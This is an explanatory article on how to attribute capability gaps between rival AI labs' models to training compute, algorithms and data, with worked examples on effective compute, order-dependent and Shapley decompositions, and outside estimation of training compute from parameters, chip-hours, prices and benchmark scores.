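# Attributing capability gaps between rival AI labs to compute, algorithms and data

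## What it means to explain a gap between two labs' models

Attributing a capability gap means working out why one AI lab's model outperforms another's, and how much of the lead each cause accounts for. The usual candidates are the amount of computation used in training, the algorithms, and the data the model learned from. Most of the tools come from research on how fast AI as a whole improves. Applying them to a pair of labs is harder, because labs publish their models' scores but seldom say how they achieved them.

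On November 4, 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. A month later, the model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American lab Anthropic, scored 65, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), listed computing power, engineering efficiency and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) as explanations, and proposed one more, AI systems that help build their successors. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, pointed to export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation. Another possible explanation is a change in the index itself. Artificial Analysis added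 harder and less public tests in late October, and the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one.

The cause of a capability gap matters to governments. Barnett (2025) notes that nations may use control over computing resources to limit a rival's AI progress. This works only to the extent that a lack of compute is what holds the rival back. Trailing labs want to know whether they can catch up without matching the leader's spending. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. A company that hires away a rival's research team is betting that the rival's lead comes from what those people know.

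### What goes into a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training sets them, in two stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor, since a good predictor of text can also be used to store it in less space. The standard measure of success is pretraining loss, and lower is better. To compute it, researchers run the model on text it has not seen, record the probability it gave to each token that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is 2 in this example.

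Much of post-training, the stage after pretraining, is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. The effect can be large. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI capability index. Two labs' models could therefore perform similarly after pretraining but differ widely in capability at release.

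Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in both stages. The research institute Epoch AI estimates it at about 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, and about 5 × 10²⁶, nearly 150 times as much, for Grok 4, which the American lab xAI released seven months later.

Everything else about the training run belongs to its recipe, which has two parts. "Algorithms" covers the model's architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters based on each batch of errors) and the training settings. "Data" covers the text, code, synthetic examples and practice tasks, along with the work of collecting and filtering them. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) makes the same distinction, but much of the literature uses "algorithmic progress" for gains from either part. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter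 calls that term probably a misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gains.

Chips and talent, commentators' two favorite explanations, act through the factors on this list. Researchers improve the recipe by testing ideas, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress on recipes is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. Under that model, a lab that doubles its experiment compute and keeps research labor fixed speeds up its progress by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. A lab with more chips can therefore train a bigger model and, given time, will also tend to have better algorithms, so it may be correct to attribute the same gap to both algorithms and chips.

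### How compute turns into capability

More training compute has consistently led to better performance, as Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarizes the record. The returns are roughly logarithmic: each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of capability, whether it takes a lab from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP or from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, although the latter step costs ten times as much. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the relationship as

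C = k log F + b

where C is capability on a scale that they fitted to many benchmarks at once, F is training compute, k is the slope and b is the height of the line. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each a family whose members shared a recipe and differed in size. The average was 0.168 (with natural logarithms), so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. On the same scale GPT-4 sits at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Tenfold compute with an unchanged recipe would thus cover a little over a third of the distance between them.

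A better recipe raises b. On a graph of capability against training compute, where each step along the compute axis is a tenfold increase, the old recipe traces a rising straight line and the new one traces a parallel line to its left. The vertical distance between the lines is the extra capability a lab gets for the same compute. The horizontal distance gives the compute multiplier, which is the factor by which the new recipe cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability.

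Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a case with made-up figures. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, using new methods. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods it calculates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. Dividing 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ gives a multiplier of about 3. The 10²⁶ is the new model's effective compute:

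effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

Effective compute is always relative to a reference recipe, here the company's own methods from the year before. To compare two labs, an analyst takes one lab's recipe as the reference and asks how much compute that lab would have needed to match the other's model. The ratio of the two labs' effective compute equals the ratio of their training compute times the multiplier between their recipes. A lab can be ten times ahead in effective compute because it used ten times as much compute, because its recipe is ten times as efficient, or through any combination of the two factors whose product is ten.

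All of this assumes that the lines are parallel, but they may not be, because some methods save a larger share of compute at larger scales. In another of Davidson's invented examples, one architecture reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the lines aren't parallel, the multiplier between two labs depends on the scale at which it is measured, so there is no single right way to divide a gap between compute and recipe.

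### Points, months and multiples

People state the size of a gap in three units. The simplest is points on a benchmark or index, which mean little outside their own scale. Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 18 points on the Intelligence Index. The company behind that index has another, built for comparisons over time, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a lead of 31 points on it, 368 to 337.

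Raschka focuses on the lag, which he measures as the time since a public proprietary model first matched the trailing model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind by December 3, only because 29 days had passed. Lag also depends on release dates, and Raschka cautions that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The other way to calculate a lag is to divide the gap in points by the rate at which the best score is rising. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A 5-point gap therefore equals a lag of seven and a half months at the old rate and four months at the new one.

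The remaining unit is the multiple of effective compute, the only one that can be split into causes. An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate it. Suppose a lab called Alder has a model that scores 6 points higher than its rival Birch's, the frontier on this index rises 12 points a year, and ten times the training compute adds 8 points if the recipe stays fixed.

- In months, the gap is 6 ÷ 12 of a year, or six months.
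- In effective compute, it is 10 to the power 6/8, or about 5.6 times.
- If Alder used twice Birch's training compute, the recipe accounts for the remaining factor of 5.6 ÷ 2, or 2.8.

Figures from Ho and colleagues allow the same conversion for real models. They estimate that the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, so a six-month lag is about 0.28 units, or roughly 5 times the effective compute at their average slope. But the slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 among the three Llama families, so the same lag could mean anything from 4 to 10 times the effective compute.

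### The leftover

The gap between Alder and Birch was easy to explain because the example gave the ratio of their training compute. Real labs mostly keep that figure private. Pachocki writes that even publishing OpenAI's loss measurements took some thought, since they show competitors where the company stands. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

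Outsiders usually have only the score, so they estimate the compute, work out how much of the gap it should explain, and credit the rest, which is b in the equation above, to "algorithms". Nobody measures b directly. It is whatever puts a model above or below the line that compute alone would predict, including better data, heavier post-training, distillation from a rival and practice on the tests that make up the index. It also includes every error in the other terms, as a few changes to the invented example show.

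| Change to the example | Gap in effective compute | Ratio of training compute | Left for the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6× | 2× | 2.8× |
| Alder used 4 times Birch's compute | 5.6× | 4× | 1.4× |
| Alder used 8 times Birch's compute | 5.6× | 8× | 0.7× |
| The true gap is 4 points | 3.2× | 2× | 1.6× |
| Tenfold compute adds only 5 points | 15.8× | 2× | 7.9× |

In the third row the verdict flips, and Birch, the lab with the weaker model, turns out to have the better recipe.

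Errors of this size are common. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the ECI by 154 to 152, with uncertainty ranges of 152 to 158 and 149 to 157. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute has a 90% interval that spans a factor of five. For Claude Opus 4.5, Epoch AI says only that the training compute was "very likely" more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For Claude 3 Opus, it inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores. That estimate may be reasonable, but it can't help explain the scores, because it assumes that the model's recipe was about as good as everyone else's.

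The part of a gap that compute doesn't explain can be mistaken for industry-wide progress, as a comparison of Grok 4 and GPT-5 shows. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, on around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's essay points out that treating this as a month of industry-wide progress implies an annual rate of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. More likely, OpenAI and xAI had training recipes of different quality all along, or one of the compute estimates is off. One of the essay author's own papers had assumed that all labs have equally good recipes at any given time, which he now calls "clearly false".

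Even an accurate estimate of the leftover would not show what caused it. On the ECI, OpenAI's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic couldn't instead have gotten the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. The scores are too sparse and noisy to distinguish between these explanations.

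On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Those overestimates made Anthropic's recipe look worse than it was. An analyst who assumed three times the actual compute would have set the recipe's multiplier at a third of its true value. McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. Anthropic cannot check this because it does not have their figures.

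## Why the shares for compute, algorithms and data are not unique

Suppose the labs shared all their figures, datasets and training logs, and could rerun one another's recipes at any size. They would then know each compute multiplier exactly, but two analysts could still disagree about how much of a gap comes from compute and how much from algorithms without either making a mistake. This happens whenever one cause changes the effect of another.

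### Improvements that grow with scale

Davidson's invented example uses mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of a model's many subnetworks, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters on every token. The multiplier is 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. If it grew steadily between those points, each tenfold increase in compute would raise it by about 30%. Davidson calls such improvements scale-dependent. On the graph of capability against compute, the new line is steeper than the old one, so the horizontal distance between them widens as compute increases.

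The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, seems to have a larger advantage over the older LSTM design in bigger training runs, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The essay also describes a mistaken rule for choosing the size of a model and the amount of text to train it on. Researchers corrected the rule only in 2022, possibly because the mistake did little harm until training runs became huge. The effect of data may also depend on scale, since Epoch AI notes that better data could change the slope of the line relating compute to capability.

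A method whose benefit grows with scale helps the lab with the bigger training run more, even if both labs read about it in the same paper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists this among the advantages of labs with a lot of compute. A lab that can only run small tests might also see almost no benefit and drop the idea.

### One gap, two splits

Two hypothetical labs train on the same data. Lab A uses 10²⁶ FLOP and a new algorithm, while Lab B uses 10²⁵ FLOP and the old one. The new algorithm multiplies effective compute by 2 at 10²⁵ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows the effective compute for each of the four combinations of compute and algorithm, as a multiple of Lab B's.

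| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1× (Lab B) | 2× |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10× | 40× (Lab A) |

If Lab A is 40 times ahead of Lab B, an analyst can divide the lead by turning Lab B's model into Lab A's one change at a time, but the shares depend on the order of the changes. Raising the compute first gives a factor of 10, and switching the algorithm then gives a factor of 4. Switching the algorithm first gives only a factor of 2, and raising the compute then gives a factor of 20, because the larger run also doubles the algorithm's benefit.

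Because capability rises with the logarithm of compute, the natural way to turn these factors into shares is to compare their logarithms. The algorithm's share of the gap is

log 4 / log 40 = 0.602 / 1.602 = 38% if compute changes first

log 2 / log 40 = 0.301 / 1.602 = 19% if the algorithm changes first

and compute gets the remaining 62% or 81%. Both splits are correct. More compute alone would have given Lab B a factor of 10, and the new algorithm alone a factor of 2, which multiply to 20. The missing factor of 2 appears only when a lab has both, and whichever change comes last gets the credit for it. Had the algorithm been worth a factor of 4 at both scales, its share would have been 38% in either order.

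Davidson's example of a company that trains a model each year has the same ambiguity. The 2026 methods had a multiplier of about 3, measured at the size of the 2026 model. The multiplier can also be measured by training a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only the 10²⁵ FLOP the company used in 2025. The old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, so the multiplier is 2.5. The 2026 model is ten times ahead of the 2025 one in effective compute, so the new methods account for either 52% or 40% of the improvement. Davidson recommends the lower multiplier for predicting whether AI research could speed up dramatically without more chips, since compute would then stay roughly constant. He guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly efficiency gains inside AI companies are based on the other method.

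Even the size of the gap depends on which algorithm is the reference. The figure of 40 compares how much compute the old algorithm would need to match each lab's model. If both lines on the graph are straight, Lab A could have matched Lab B's model with about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new algorithm, so by that measure it is only 17 times ahead. The percentages stay the same because changing the reference algorithm rescales all the logarithms equally.

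### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley decomposition, which comes from game theory, averages over every order in which the causes can be added. For each order, the analyst records the factor that each cause contributes when it is added, then averages the logarithms of those factors. The algorithm contributes 4 in one order and 2 in the other, for a geometric mean of √8, or about 2.8. Compute contributes 10 and 20, for a geometric mean of about 14. On a log scale, the algorithm's share is 28% and compute's is 72%.

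The advantages of the average are that the shares always add up to the whole gap, no cause benefits from its position in the order, and everyone who starts from the same table gets the same answer. Researchers at MIT have used it to summarize a regression across hundreds of models.

But the method divides the extra factor of 2 equally between compute and the algorithm, and nothing about the training runs requires this. The 2.8 also doesn't match the result of any experiment in the example. Lab B would gain a factor of 2 by adopting the new algorithm, and Lab A would lose a factor of 4 by giving it up.

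The result also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the new algorithm consists of an architecture and an optimizer, each useless without the other. If the analyst lists them separately, there are three causes and six possible orders. Compute contributes a factor of 10 in four of the orders and 20 in the two where it comes last. Its share falls to 69%, and the combined share of the architecture and optimizer rises from 28% to 31%, although the models are the same.

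The method also needs every entry in the table, but Lab A and Lab B between them trained only two of the four models. With compute, algorithms and data as separate causes, there would be eight models, and someone would have to train or estimate the other six. When those estimates are available, the range from 19% to 38% is more informative than the average because it shows how much of the gap depends on having both causes together.

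### How each cause produces the others

In the example, compute and algorithms interact but are otherwise separate. In a real lab, each helps to produce the other.

Some algorithms matter mostly because they make large training runs possible. An LSTM processes text one token at a time, which makes it hard to spread the work over many chips, while a Transformer processes all the tokens in a training passage at once. ZeRO, a technique from 2020, divides the memory needed for training among many chips, so labs can train models too big for one chip. A lab that uses such methods to train a larger model will look like a lab with more compute.

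Gains from software that keeps chips busy can be credited to either compute or algorithms. To convert operations into dollars, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining uses between 15% and 35% of a chip's theoretical speed. A lab at the top of that range would get 2.3 times as many operations from the same chips as a lab at the bottom. An analyst who counts operations would credit the difference to compute, even though better engineering caused it.

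Developing algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test them. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on research and development compute with their spending on the final training runs of released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024. They accounted for 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai (also called Zhipu), each over a one-year period. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. All three companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

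These shares are rough. They measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on the video generator Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, although that is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

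Synthetic data can be counted as either data or compute. A practice problem written by a lab's own model is data when the final run uses it, but the lab used compute to produce it. If a rival's model wrote the problem, as in distillation, some of the compute used to produce it was the rival's.

Differences in labs' total budgets can therefore affect their models even when their final runs are the same size. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's figures, shown below in millions of dollars, cover different parts of the year, so the last column extends the two Chinese companies' spending to twelve months at the same rate.

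| Company | Period in 2025 | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | R&D compute, full-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full year | 4,100 | 2,700 | 4,100 |
| MiniMax | First nine months | 142 | 38 | 189 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | First half | 183 | 9 | 366 |

Extended to a full year, Anthropic's spending on compute for research and development and for serving users was about 11 times that of Z.ai and MiniMax combined. The ratio for research and development alone is more relevant, because serving users does little to improve the current model. On that measure, Anthropic spent about 7 times as much as the two combined, or about 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. OpenAI probably spent far more than any of them. It has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

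Anthropic's numbers in the table come from press reports, but the company's later filing for a stock-market listing supports the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's expense for the first half of 2025 as $2.334 billion. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it doubles every six months, so the second half would be about $4.7 billion and the full year $7.0 billion, close to the table's $6.8 billion.

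### How much compute does a new algorithm need?

Good ideas may not require large research budgets, even when labs have them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each innovation's original paper had taken.

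Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the Transformer in 2017 used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about 85,000 times as much compute. FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central step in the Transformer, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Methods that do the same mathematics more efficiently, for example, can be shown to work without a full training run. They may still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO is one of the nine, but its developers tested it on machines with nearly 600 times the capacity of the one used for the Transformer.

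Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

The catalogue includes only successful experiments that researchers published, which partly explains why these findings may seem inconsistent with the labs' spending. It leaves out failed attempts, the earlier work that an idea builds on, and much of the testing needed to show that the idea still works at scale. For a scale-dependent method, that testing may account for most of the cost. Among the innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But Barnett points out that researchers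 would probably have used compute more carefully if they had had less of it, so the amounts they used may exceed what they needed.

Barnett's catalogue covers published methods, which any competitor can copy, and this is the larger problem for comparing labs. A lasting difference between two labs' algorithms is more likely to come from methods that one of them has kept secret. The catalogue excludes the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Barnett acknowledges that their innovations may have different requirements.

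Other researchers assume a stronger link between compute and algorithmic progress. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute slows algorithmic progress too. *My picture of the present in AI* treats researchers' labor and experiment compute as separate inputs to algorithmic progress. It estimates that when AI tools make engineering 1.6 times as fast, overall progress becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because faster engineering doesn't supply more compute for experiments.

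### What differed, and what would have closed the gap

People who ask why one lab's model is better may want to know how the two final training runs differ, or what the trailing lab would have needed to catch up. These two questions can have completely different answers.

Suppose two labs start with the same recipe and have equally good researchers, but one has ten times the experiment compute. In the Greenblatt model that Tadepalli uses, the richer lab's recipe improves 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast. If the poorer lab makes its recipe 3 times as efficient over a year, the richer lab makes its own 3^2.8, or about 22, times as efficient. Both then train a model with the same number of operations, and the richer lab leads by a factor of about 7. A comparison of the final runs would attribute the whole lead to the recipe and none to compute, even though the poorer lab could have prevented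 the gap by buying more chips for experiments.

The reverse can happen too, because a lab may use methods that another lab discovered. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its first well-known reasoning model, with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It guesses that o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, took ten times as much, but calls that guess speculative. If the figures are right, DeepSeek got similar results on some tests with a much more efficient training run. The comparison leaves out the resources OpenAI used to find out that this kind of training worked.

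Epoch AI considers whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for it by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of their models. Each would narrow the gap only to the extent that it helped the smaller labs more than the leaders. Copying often goes both ways, since the leaders also read papers and hire people from smaller labs. Epoch AI reports hearing that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within about two weeks of their announcement. Even a lab that knew exactly what to copy would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders kept improving.

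If copying saved a great deal of research, trailing labs should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the three companies they studied. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as the theory predicts, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's. This is weak evidence either way, because there are only three companies and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model.

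Epoch AI tentatively concludes that training on a rival's outputs could shrink a tenfold compute gap several-fold, but that the three approaches together probably can't close it. It doubts that poorer labs will out-invent the leaders, partly because scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models all came from companies with a lot of compute. That doesn't show that compute made the difference, especially since the original Transformer experiments needed so little. The same companies also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

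Export controls could keep a rival behind even if Barnett is right that they barely slow algorithmic progress. In the earlier example, if Lab B had discovered the new algorithm on its own, Lab A's lead would have fallen from 40 times to 20 times. Lab B would have had the same algorithm but a tenth of Lab A's compute.

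## Estimating a rival's training compute from outside

Attributing a capability gap to compute or to algorithms and data requires knowing the training compute of both models. Papers and other sources often omit this figure, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a public database of AI models. The two main ways to estimate it use either the size of the model and its training data, or the chips used and how long they ran. When neither is possible, analysts infer training compute from the model's cost or benchmark scores.

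### Parameters and tokens

The standard formula for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. The formula ignores attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes little compute for short passages but more for longer ones.

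The DeepSeek-V3 technical report gives both inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts and uses only 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total number of parameters would give an answer 18 times too high. For a closed model, an outsider may not know either number.

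Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so all 405 billion parameters count toward the compute estimate. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, so Llama took 11 to 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. This is one of the few comparisons between labs where the compute ratio is not in serious doubt.

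### Chips and hours

The second formula is

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

where utilization is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It provides a check on the first formula when a lab publishes enough to use both.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which works out to 54 days. An H800 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so in those 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds the cluster could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed. The estimate from the token count was 3.3 × 10²⁴, which implies a utilization of 35%. That is plausible, since Denain and Wu assumed a range of 15% to 35% for pretraining, though it is at the top of that range. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are therefore consistent with its token count.

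Someone who knew only the chip-hours would have found the compute harder to estimate, because the same range of utilization gives anything from 1.4 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. An analyst who used the 8-bit peak and still assumed 35% utilization would have estimated 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, double the real amount.

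For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which have the same 16-bit peak, and a utilization of 38% to 43%. Those figures give 4.2 × 10²⁵ to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is 10% to 25% above the estimate based on the token count, even though Meta's disclosure was good. The reported hours may include post-training and time lost to crashes.

Outsiders sometimes know roughly how many chips a closed lab has. Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers in September 2026. But a lab divides its chips among training, experiments and serving users. If a company with 100,000 H100s used them all for training for 90 days at 35% utilization, it would perform 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If it used half of them for 30 days at the same utilization, it would perform 4.5 × 10²⁵, a sixth as many, and satellite photographs of the data center would look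 the same in both cases.

### Costs, prices and speed

Outsiders who know what a model cost to train can easily convert that figure into chip-hours. In March 2025 the writer Ethan Mollick corrected an article after Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek used to estimate its own model's cost, $20 million to $50 million buys 10 to 25 million chip-hours. On H100s at 35% utilization, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

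It is less clear whether Anthropic included the cost of training the base model in the budget. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, so they may share one.

A lab's prices give a more indirect estimate. Processing one input token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the cost of serving a model suggests its size. Suppose a lab charges $5 for a million input tokens, and $1.50 of that covers the chips. At $2 an hour, $1.50 pays for 45 minutes on an H100. If the chip runs at half its peak speed, it does 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, enough to process a million tokens through a model with 670 billion active parameters. The analyst still has to guess how much text the lab trained on. If it used 60 tokens per parameter, training took 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

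If the chip runs at 35% of its peak instead, the model has 470 billion active parameters and the training compute is 7.9 × 10²⁵. Lowering this one guess by 30% halves the compute estimate, because a smaller model would also have trained on less text. The profit margin is also a guess that affects the estimate just as much, and a lab doesn't have to set prices in proportion to its costs.

Serving speed is another clue to a model's size, since a chip can produce text faster if it has fewer parameters to read from memory. Epoch AI uses speed to suggest that OpenAI's "mini" models are several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. The method works better for comparing models from one company than models from different companies, which may use different chips or spread a model over more of them.

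### Working back from the score

If a lab reveals nothing useful about a model's size or hardware, an analyst can still estimate its training compute by running benchmarks on it and finding the amount of compute at which models usually get those scores. Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a study of how fast Chinese training compute was growing. It kept the results out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of its estimates.

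This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a study of compute trends. It fails when someone uses the estimate to explain the score, as the equation from Ho and colleagues makes plain. In that equation, capability is C = k log F + b, where F is training compute and b reflects the recipe. The analyst knows C but not F or b, so the usual solution is to assume a typical recipe, b₀, and solve for compute:

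log F = (C − b₀) / k

To find how good the recipe was, the next step would be to subtract the effect of compute from the score. But

C − k log F = C − (C − b₀) = b₀

whatever the score was. Every lab turns out to have a typical recipe, because the analyst assumed so at the start.

Suppose a lab's recipe raises its model's score 0.28 units above the usual level for its compute. With the average slope of 0.168, imputing compute from the score overestimates it by a factor of e^(0.28/0.168), or about 5.3, and attributes none of the lead to the recipe. Imputation overestimates compute for labs with efficient recipes and underestimates it for labs with inefficient ones, so it hides the differences that an attribution is supposed to find.

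An imputed compute figure is most likely to mislead when it appears in a table beside measured ones and a later reader doesn't check where it came from.

### A measured model against a guessed one

Epoch AI estimates training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1. The R1 figure is measured but the o1 figure is a guess, and the tenfold difference between them makes DeepSeek look far more efficient.

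The estimate of R1's training compute is well supported. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sister model trained on the same base, took about a fifth as much compute. Adding that fifth gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1.

For o1, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training took relatively little compute. OpenAI has since published loss figures that support the first assumption. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves") reports that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss. But the estimate also needs GPT-4o's training compute, one of 11 figures that Epoch AI had imputed from benchmark scores. If Epoch AI started from that figure, part of the tenfold difference comes from assuming that OpenAI's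 recipe was typical.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. It calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". By that definition, o1 could have used anywhere from 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or between a third of R1's compute and 300 times as much. The true range is surely narrower, since OpenAI is unlikely to have trained o1 with less compute than DeepSeek used for R1. Still, the tenfold ratio between the o1 and R1 estimates is too uncertain to support a claim about how much better DeepSeek's methods were.

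### Anthropic's correction

Labs seldom confirm or reject outside estimates of their training compute. Anthropic gave an unusual chance to test them on December 4, 2026, when it said that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier, and many had used much less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its internal research.

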